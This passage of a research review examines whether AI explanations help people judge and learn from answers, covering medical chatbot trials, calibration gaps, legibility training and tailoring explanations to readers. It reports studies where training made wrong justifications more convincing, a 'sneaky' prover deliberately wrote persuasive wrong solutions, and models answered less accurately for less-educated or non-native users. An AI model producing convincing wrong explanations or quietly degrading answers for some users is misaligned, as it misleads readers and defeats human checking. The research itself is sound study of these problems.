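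Some of the loss in the conversations came from the models' mistakes. In two of the 30 transcripts, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two others, it gave too much weight to a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave a participant part of a US phone number and then recommended calling "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. In these cases the model misunderstood the user or chose the wrong advice, and clearer sentences wouldn't have fixed that.

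Participants also had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 38.7% were correct. This is only slightly better than the 34.0% expected from choosing at random among the chatbots' suggestions.

This part of the loss is the most likely to reflect poor explanation. A list of one serious possibility and two unlikely ones is of little use to a patient who can't tell which is which, and the models were better able to rank the conditions than most participants were. A clearer answer might have identified the most urgent condition and the symptom that pointed to it. But participants could also have understood the advice and rejected it, or forgotten a condition before filling in the form. Bean and colleagues didn't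 ask participants to explain the chatbots' suggestions in their own words, so the results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

In ChatBench, the chatbot's failure to give the right answer was a bigger problem than users ignoring a right answer. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user wrongly answered a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts.

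| What GPT-4o provided in the conversation | Share of these conversations |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% |
| No clear answer | 43% |
| A wrong answer | 21% |

In 69% of these conversations, the user's opening request wasn't a close rephrasing of the benchmark question. Poor explanation could account for some of the 36% in which the correct answer appeared but the user chose another, and perhaps for some of the cases without a clear answer. It probably doesn't account for the wrong answers. Another instance of GPT-4o sorted the conversations into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

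The two studies found most of the loss in different places, probably because their tasks differed. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, which a user who receives it can select, while a person with a headache has to weigh several possibilities and decide what to do. A clear explanation therefore matters more when the user has more left to work out after reading the response.

Users can also help a model give a better answer. Chang and colleagues examined questions that a model got right less than 10% of the time on its own but that users answered correctly with its help. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the correct answer, which suggests that how the user asked helped. In about 10%, the model started with a wrong or unclear answer and improved during the conversation. A good user-with-AI score may therefore reflect the person's questions as much as the model's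 explanations.

### What people learn from an answer

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the user learned anything, because they may have copied it. Chang and colleagues noticed in pilot studies that people tended to accept the chatbot's first answer to college mathematics questions, which were too hard for most of them. To find out what people have learned, researchers have to test what they can do afterwards when they can't rely on the model's answer.

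*Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total. People learned about a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either an AI summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice on it for someone else.

Participants who used AI summaries felt they had learned less than those who used web links, and they put less effort into their advice. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like other participants' advice. Readers who didn't know how the writers had learned about the topic found it less helpful and were less inclined to follow it. The difference remained when both groups had access to the same core facts. Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people who use web links have to find, compare and combine information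 themselves, and a summary removes that work.

If they are right, a clear summary can teach less because it is so easy to read. That would matter to a horticulture student, though it might not matter to the gardener who only wants her hydrangeas to be blue again. The experiments are therefore evidence about the effects of ready-made summaries more than about unclear writing. They also don't test whether people learn more from models with higher benchmark scores.

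### Newer models and more expert users

The GPT-4o, Llama and Command R+ models in the two main experiments all date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users' results would also improve or the shortfall would just grow.

Some later studies found much larger benefits. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biology experience difficult questions from eight benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. Some could use several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had only the internet. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, the novices with models also outscored experts who used the internet but no AI.

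The models alone still often did better than the people using them, even though participants had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and could check one model's answer against another's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people weren't making full use of the models. The study had only 57 participants, and most completed a single task, so its estimates are less certain than you might expect from the number of benchmarks.

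The benefit was less consistent in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which access to models helped beginners succeed at one task sooner and with fewer attempts. But participants who used the models more didn't perform better. One possible reason is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask next or notice that an answer is incomplete. The paper also acknowledges that people with more practice at using the models might have gained more.

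People with medical training have been more accurate when working with a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help, but citations made them more likely to accept its advice, whether right or wrong.

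Medical training probably helps with both losses on the user's side, because a physician knows which symptoms to report and can often tell which suggestions are implausible. But these studies also used different models and tasks from the UK experiment, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the users' knowledge.

Even physicians who use a model don't reliably match the model working alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomized trials. In the earliest, from 2024, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial, it improved their decisions about patient care but made them slower. In a 2026 trial, AI assistance improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources. Physicians with AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone in either of the later trials.

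Newer studies more often find that AI assistance helps people, but they don't show that the shortfall has narrowed. The evidence is thinnest for the public seeking medical advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published research, found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, and most of their evidence was people's own reports of how they used chatbots and what they thought of them.

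There is no known direct replication of the UK experiment with newer models. The closest is a trial in China that Syfrah (2025), a website that tracks clinical trials, lists as completed in July 2025. The trial aimed to enroll 6,360 adults. Each participant read one of 48 short medical scenarios and guessed the cause and the urgency, then looked for information with either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, v3 and r1, and answered again. The researchers also tested 33 physicians and the models alone on the same scenarios, which would let them calculate both the benefit and the shortfall. The registry entry, last updated in November 2025, gives no results.

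## Experiments on whether explanations help readers judge an answer

In the UK medical experiment, the chatbots suggested a mixture of right and wrong conditions, and participants were barely better than chance at telling them apart. A good explanation should help readers notice when a step doesn't follow or the answer is only a guess. An explanation that only makes an answer more convincing does harm whenever the answer is wrong.

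To test whether explanations help readers judge a model's answers, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong answers, vary the explanations, and ask which answers they believe.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer. Software can often read out this probability, but users don't normally see it.

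Confidence is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers someone rates as 80% likely to be right really are right. To measure how far off it is, researchers group the answers by confidence and calculate

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in group × |average confidence − accuracy|).

The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's.

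Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The discrimination gap is the model's score minus the readers' score.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. This table groups its answers first by the model's confidence and then by the confidence of people who read its explanations.

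| Whose confidence | Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Model | 40% | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Readers | 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Readers | 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% |

The model's calibration error is 0. The readers' error is ½ × 30 + ½ × 20 = 25 percentage points, so the calibration gap is 25 points.

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model is more confident in the right answer in 12 pairs and equally confident in 10. Counting each tie as half, its discrimination is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. The readers' discrimination is (6 + 6) / 24, or 0.5, so the discrimination gap is 0.21.

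A general warning that the model makes mistakes might persuade these readers to lower every rating by 25 points. Their calibration error would fall to 5 points, but they still couldn't tell which answers were wrong. They would need information specific to each answer, which an explanation might provide.

### Length and expressed doubt

In their first experiment, Steyvers and colleagues used exam questions from MMLU answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both now old, and trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Participants read each answer with the model's usual explanation and estimated how likely it was to be right. The models' own confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the readers' estimates did, with discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78 compared with 0.59 to 0.60.

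Readers were also too confident on the exam questions. The researchers chose many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only about half right, and someone who expected a chatbot to be as reliable as usual would look overconfident. But this doesn't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When readers rejected the model's answer and chose their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

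A second experiment varied the confidence and length of the explanations. Each one opened by saying that the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and gave long reasons, short reasons or none. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34. Readers trusted answers more when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. But the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was. Both scores are low, probably because the researchers assigned the confident and doubtful wording without regard to the model's real confidence.

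They then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's real confidence, to simulate a model that expresses that confidence. Both gaps narrowed. A few words about the model's confidence helped readers more than a hundred words of explanation, provided that the confidence was a good guide to the model's accuracy.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their planned analysis before collecting the data. Each of the 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The response came with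 an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

| Participants' accuracy | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the model was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When the model was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, which is what a good explanation should do.

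Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale of 1 to 7. Explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. A preference vote based on how convincing an explanation seems would also do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. Even when the model was wrong, an explanation reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%, so a lack of further questions is poor evidence that an answer helped the reader.

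Explanations can still raise overall accuracy, because agreeing with a model that is usually right is a good policy. Without sources, adding an explanation gained 11.0 points when the model was right and lost 4.6 when it was wrong. For a model that is right in a fraction *q* of cases, the net effect is

11.0*q* − 4.6(1 − *q*),

which is positive whenever *q* is above about 0.29. At 90% accuracy the gain would be more than nine points, if people agreed with the model as readily as they did with Theta. A high user-with-AI score can therefore come from explanations that persuade people equally well of everything. To find out whether readers can judge the answers, researchers have to report results for right and wrong answers separately.

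Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants were right 30.3% of the time with these explanations and 16.7% with the consistent ones. Kim and colleagues didn't create the contradictions on purpose, so the three questions may also have been easier in other ways. Most participants still accepted the wrong answers even when the explanations contradicted themselves.

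Most participants also ignored the sources (189 of the 308 never opened one). When the model was wrong, people who had opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who hadn't. People who click on links may be more careful in general, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. The links were also real and relevant, unlike some sources in chatbot answers.

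### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, found very different results for two kinds of problem. The first was a visual puzzle in which the solver picks the shape that completes a grid. In one study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw a model's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the answer but increased after the explanation.

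In a larger study, researchers divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked without the model, and another saw only the model's answer. The other three saw the answer with either a written explanation, a heatmap of the image, or the probability the model gave to each option. Each student attempted ten puzzles, and the model was right on six of them. The researchers measured how often students rejected the model's wrong answers and chose the right ones.

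Students with written explanations recovered in 16.2% of cases, and students with probabilities in 37.5%. This is at best suggestive evidence for replacing explanations with probabilities. Each group made only 80 such attempts, so the percentages correspond to 13 and 30 recoveries. The revised version of the paper reports that recovery didn't differ significantly across the four groups with AI help (*p* = .055). If all four kinds of help were equally effective, differences at least this large would occur in about one in 18 experiments. The explanations and probabilities also came from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a specialised puzzle-solving network respectively. One model's mistakes may have been more tempting than the other's.

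The second kind of problem came from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and involved analyzing a short argument. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and again six out of ten were right.

| What students saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
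| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the model's explanations helped students accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Students who read them were the only group more accurate than the model itself, which scored 60%. They also rated these explanations clearer than the experts'. The advantage in overall accuracy is large and statistically significant. The evidence on recovery alone is less certain, because the paper reports the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, and one of them is probably a copying error.

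Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written arguments because readers can compare each claim with the passage. With a puzzle, readers have to translate each sentence back into shapes and positions. Showing readers the model's probabilities may have worked poorly on the LSAT because the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which would mislead them. The two studies used different models, so the type of problem may not be the only cause of the difference in their results.

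### Problems too hard for the reader

In Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, the readers had little chance of checking the answers themselves. The researchers recruited high-school graduates, in five groups of 25, and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

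The percentages of right and wrong answers that people accepted follow, to within rounding, from the accuracy figures in the paper.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Argument that the answer is correct | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |
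| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Arguments for and against led to the most balanced judgements and were the only explanations that clearly made people in this sample less likely to accept wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format improves people's ability to tell right from wrong. Their figures are less decisive, because people who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate overall, and people who saw no explanation were the least accurate. With about 100 wrong answers per group, each acceptance rate has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the order of the groups could easily change in a larger study.

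Still, even the best groups scored only 60%, when guessing would give 50%. A fluent explanation of a physics problem doesn't help much if the reader can't tell whether it applies the right law.

### Whether accurate models make their errors easier to spot

Benchmark scores would be a better guide to communication than they otherwise seem if more accurate models also wrote explanations that exposed their errors. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. A rater judges whether an answer is right, first from the answer alone and then with the model's justification. The researchers sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the rater's first judgement was correct. The score is the rater's accuracy with the justification, averaged equally across the four groups, so a rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5 however accurate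 the model is.

Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five benchmarks. The most accurate models tended to score lowest on this measure, and weak ones such as OLMo2-7B often scored highest. Two small models became much more accurate during training, gaining up to 56 percentage points on school arithmetic, but their scores on this measure changed little. Training on preferred responses made some errors harder to catch. Before this training, raters who had first accepted a wrong answer from Tulu3.1-8B caught the mistake 71.7% of the time after reading the justification. After the training, they caught it 60.2% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made bad justifications more fluent.

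The raters in these comparisons were AI models. In a small check, their judgements agreed only moderately with students' judgements (a kappa of about 0.5). Strong models also make most of their mistakes on hard questions, where errors are difficult to spot, and the scoring only partly corrects for this.

A reader may still be better off with the stronger model, even if its explanations are worse at revealing errors, because it makes far fewer of them. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and readers catch half its errors, while another is right 95% of the time and readers catch a fifth of its errors. Readers would believe a wrong answer in 15% of cases with the first model and 4% with the second.

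Training for accuracy can also make explanations worse directly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as the training went on. This fault appeared without a length penalty and differs from the dense prose that such penalties can produce.

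The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover earned rewards when the verifier accepted its solutions, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest misleading solutions, so the helpful prover had to write correct solutions that even a weak verifier could distinguish from convincing wrong ones.

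By the end of training, contractors could judge the model's helpful solutions about as well as those it wrote before training, and the model was considerably more accurate than it had been at the start. But it was less accurate than the version trained only for correctness, by about 60% to 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the model solved problems well but its solutions were hard to check, possibly because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

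Later work suggests that this loss of accuracy is avoidable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weak verifier could check. The original solutions were right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten ones 56.9%, while their version of the older method reached only 22.3%. They didn't test the rewritten solutions on people, so the study doesn't show that readers benefit.

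*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers use "legibility" to mean both easy to read and easy to check, though reasoning can seem coherent while omitting a step that only a strong model could fill in.

### When explanations help

Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations seldom improve people's decisions because they seldom let people verify the answer. Most of these experiments fit that view. Explanations helped most on the LSAT questions, where readers could check the explanation against the passage without special knowledge. They did little for people judging trivia or entrance-exam physics, who mostly had to trust the model. The visual puzzles are a partial exception, since the shapes were on the page too, but checking a description against them may have been almost as hard as solving the puzzle.

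Explanations also help little when readers can judge the answer without them. Zhu and colleagues gave 19 undergraduates competition mathematics problems that most of them could handle. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. AI raters that had to respond immediately, without working through the problem, improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with a justification. So explanations probably help most when readers couldn't have judged the answer alone but can check the steps once they see them.

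Rewriting an explanation doesn't necessarily make it easier to check. When Zhu and colleagues changed only the style of the explanations, or added wording to reflect the model's confidence, raters were no better at catching errors. The result for confidence wording conflicts with the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, which used human readers and different models. New information did help raters, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at a mathematics problem or the results of an outside fact check.

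Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) observe in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* that people rarely have the time, expertise or motivation to check every claim. They propose marking whether each statement quotes a source, paraphrases it or draws an inference from it, so that readers can concentrate on the inferences. They haven't yet tested the idea.

The patient with a positive test result can easily use a calculator to check an explanation that counts 9 ill people among 98 positive results. If the model had miscounted, she might notice. "FP mass swamps" gives her nothing to check, so she would have to take the answer on trust whether it was 9% or 90%.

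## Tests of fitting an explanation to its reader

Fitting an explanation to its reader, or audience calibration, requires inferring what the reader knows, predicting what they will find hard, and adjusting the text. For example, an explanation that a patient can check with a calculator may seem slow to a statistician, who would prefer one line of algebra.

Suppose the patient writes, "My test is positive and the leaflet says it catches 90% of cases, so am I 90% likely to be ill?" Her message shows that she has read the leaflet but hasn't considered how rare the illness is. A model that infers this can predict that she will struggle to see why the answer isn't 90%, and can explain it with counts out of 1,000 people instead of the word "prevalence". If the model mistakes her for a nurse, it will probably also misjudge what she will find difficult and how to explain it. Even if it recognises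 that she is a layperson, it could fail to predict that "false positive" needs explaining, or predict this but only write a shorter explanation with the same jargon.

### Inferring what the reader knows

Someone's past answers should reveal more about what they know than a single chat message does. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) tests whether models can use such a record by giving them a student's earlier answers and asking them to predict how the student will do on other questions. All the models barely matched a trivial baseline, so the histories hardly helped them. They also predicted correct answers too often, and were much better at predicting students' right answers than their wrong ones. A model with this bias is likely to skip steps that the reader needs. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) cites another recent finding that leading models do poorly at identifying what a learner currently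 understands.

A chatbot usually has much less information about its reader, and researchers have tried two ways of getting more. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that estimates expertise from the wording of a question and the way the user types it. The system in *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) asks the user questions before it answers. The tests of this system used simulated users, whose prompts specified an expertise level and listed the concepts they did and didn't know. Real people may not describe their knowledge so accurately, and some will find the questions annoying.

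A model can also check the reader's understanding while explaining. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior* (2025), a language model sometimes did this by asking people questions, which seemed to help in some cases. But it asked them inconsistently and tended towards monologues that gave people little chance to respond.

### Predicting what will be hard

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested whether 21 models could predict which exam questions people find difficult. The 4,183 questions came from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the two sections of the SAT, a US college admission test. This task is only a stand-in for predicting which part of an explanation will confuse a reader, but the predictions can be checked against difficulty ratings from trials with real students.

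The models saw each question with its correct answer and estimated how hard the question was. The researchers then compared the models' ranking of the questions with the students' results. In a separate test, the models answered the questions themselves. The table gives averages over the four exams for six of the models.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Correlation with human difficulty | Correlation after averaging several role-played estimates |
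|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 0.34 | 0.47 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.44. If difficulty and the estimates both roughly follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation correctly picks the harder of two questions about 65% of the time. GPT-5's 0.34 corresponds to about 62%. The study didn't ask teachers to make the same predictions, so it is hard to say how poor these results are by human standards.

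Calculated from Li and colleagues' figures for all 21 models, the correlation between a model's accuracy on the exams and its success at predicting difficulty is 0.90, because weak models were bad at both. Yet Li and colleagues write that high performance often hinders estimating difficulty. The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand* also says the models are too capable to reproduce the struggles of weaker learners.

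Among the nine models that answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, the same correlation is only about 0.17. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but range restriction would produce a drop like this. An exam score can therefore help a buyer rule out very weak models, but it is little help in identifying which of the leading ones best anticipates a reader's difficulties. GPT-5's rank also depended on the subject. It was the best model on the medical exam, at 0.36, but reached only 0.25 on SAT mathematics, where GPT-4o reached 0.55.

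The models' answers are better evidence for the curse of knowledge. More than 90% of the models got the right answer to 70.4% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students. When a model answers hard and easy questions equally well, its mistakes are little help in predicting where people go wrong.

Li and colleagues also told the models to play a weak, average or strong student, which usually changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 answered 94.6% of the medical questions correctly as itself and 93.9% as a weak student, so it would be a poor stand-in for a struggling reader.

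Having a model play a single student changed its difficulty estimates erratically, but averaging the estimates from all the roles raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to random errors cancelling out, because the models showed little sign of thinking like the students they played. They gave the models no examples of real students' mistakes, though such examples might have helped.

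### Adjusting the text

A model that is told the reader's level may still fail to write for it. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to answer 400 "why" questions for adults whose education ended at elementary school, high school or graduate school, once for each level. Three people then read each explanation and judged which level it suited, without knowing which one GPT-4 had been given.

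The majority judgement matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most explanations seemed to suit someone with a high-school education, whatever the intended level. For 40 of the questions, the researchers also found explanations on the web, taking the simplest from a Reddit forum for beginners and the most advanced from research papers. These matched the intended level 79% of the time. The researchers could search many texts for a good fit, while GPT-4 had only one attempt. But the researchers weren't experts in the subjects, and anyone with a search engine could have done the same.

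GPT-4 did adjust its writing somewhat to the reader's level of education. About 43% of the words in its elementary-school explanations were outside a list of 2,000 common words, compared with 55% in its graduate-school ones. Three smaller models from other developers also used uncommon words more often for more educated readers. But the readability scores for the different levels overlapped heavily. If GPT-4's scores follow a bell curve, a random elementary-school explanation would score as easier to read than a random high-school one only about two-thirds of the time.

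Joshi and colleagues then asked people at each level whether an explanation gave them new information and connected it to something they already knew. For this experiment they used only GPT-4 explanations that the earlier readers had placed at the right level, which should have favoured GPT-4. People still found the web explanations about 20% more informative in relative terms. Physics graduates were the hardest to satisfy, and found the graduate-level GPT-4 explanation informative for only 19% of questions. Some of them probably already knew the answers to questions such as why the sky is blue, so they were likely to give any explanation a low rating.

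*Mind the Prompt* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for explanations of automated plans in construction and agriculture. Readers judged whether each explanation was meant for an AI expert, an industry expert or a non-expert, and were right 49.8% of the time for construction and 62.4% for agriculture. But participants reported understanding the plans better after reading an adapted explanation than after the initial one. An explanation can therefore help its reader even when other people can't tell who it is for.

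#### Several versions of one answer

Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested newer models on a related task. Each model received 98 scientific questions with expert-written answers and rewrote every answer in five versions. The simplest was for a college student, followed by versions for a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. The researchers measured three things that should increase from each version to the next:

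- jargon, as the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones
- information, as the number of separate facts that GPT-4.1 found in the text
- length in characters

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on jargon, which increased at all four steps for 46% of the questions, compared with 33% for information. These percentages are low, but the test is demanding because a model must get all four steps right. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, a model that got each one right 82% of the time would get all four right about 45% of the time.

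The steps weren't equally difficult. Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased jargon between the last two versions for only 55% of the questions, close to chance, so it must have done much better on the earlier steps. But a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher in the same field may not need different texts. Panigrahi and August repeated the test with a wider range of readers, from a child to an expert, and still found that models changed complexity unreliably.

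Length was much easier to control. DeepSeek-V3.1 increased it at every step for 97 of the 98 questions. Someone who asks for a simpler answer can therefore expect a shorter one, but not necessarily one with less jargon. A shorter text may not be what a beginner needs. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) instructed its assistant to write in more detail for novices, with step-by-step directions, and to be brief with experts. Panigrahi and August's length measure would penalize this approach, although they recognise that simplifying a text can make it longer.

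### Subject knowledge and teaching skill

Tutoring combines all three steps, since a tutor must find a student's mistake, see what caused it and choose a hint the student can use. In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) tested models on both solving mathematics problems and responding to students. To score the responses, they trained a separate model that could distinguish expert teachers' replies from novices' with high accuracy. They found that models good at solving problems weren't necessarily good at teaching.

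Later benchmarks report similar results. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), which covers schooling up to grade 8, reports that models are proficient at problems with checkable solutions but much weaker at applying teaching principles. *CSTutorBench* (2026) tests small models as programming tutors. Larger models tended to do better, but one designed for writing code did badly, apparently because of its specialisation. A code-writing model has learned to produce the solution, while a tutor often has to withhold the solution and give a hint.

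Training can considerably improve how well a model teaches. *Sherpa* (2026) trained a model to adapt its teaching to the student and tested it on MathTutorBench. The table shows the four scores for the quality of the model's replies.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding the student step by step | 33.1% | 72.0% |
| Guiding the student, harder version | 32.4% | 67.3% |
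| Following teaching instructions | 74.0% | 90.3% |
| Following teaching instructions, harder version | 70.6% | 87.2% |

The average rose from 52.5% to 79.2%. Low teaching scores therefore don't reflect a fixed limit of language models, and developers could train models to explain better. But these scores measure how much the replies look like good teaching, and a student may not learn more from a reply that resembles an expert's.

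#### Ratings of real lessons

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compared judgements of teaching with what children learned. Using transcripts of mathematics lessons from American classrooms in grades 4 and 5, 16 models rated seven aspects of the teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with students' mistakes. Experts had already rated the same lessons from video. Test results showed how much each teacher's students had improved over the year compared with what their earlier results predicted.

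To compare two sets of ratings, the researchers looked at every pair of lessons and checked whether both sets put them in the same order:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs,

leaving aside an adjustment for ties. If a model's ratings agreed with the learning data on 45 pairs out of 100 and disagreed on 55, *τ* would be −0.10. The model would then tend to prefer the lessons of teachers whose students learned less.

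The models agreed with one another more than with the experts, and their ratings were often negatively aligned with learning. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' were no better aligned with learning, and many were worse. Combining several models often worsened the alignment, even when the researchers gave more weight to models that scored higher on teaching benchmarks. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in error, so a better model would probably not have solved the problem.

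Yearly test gains are a very noisy measure of a single lesson, and the models read only part of a transcript. Noise normally pulls *τ* towards zero instead of making it negative. But the models rated lessons so similarly that a chance pattern in this set could have affected them all in the same way, so their results shouldn't count as 16 separate confirmations. The result is stronger evidence that models are poor judges of which teaching works than that they prefer bad teaching. Poor judgment of teaching is a serious problem for any test of explanations that relies on an AI grader.

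### Less accurate answers for some readers

Fitting an answer to the reader should change how a model explains something, but not the facts it gives. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found that models sometimes changed the facts too. The study tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with a short biography of the user before each question.

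On the questions about misconceptions, all three were significantly less accurate for users with less education and for non-native speakers of English. The largest drop was for users who were both. One experiment used pairs of biographies that differed only in education. These are the percentages of science questions that each model answered correctly:

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
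|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

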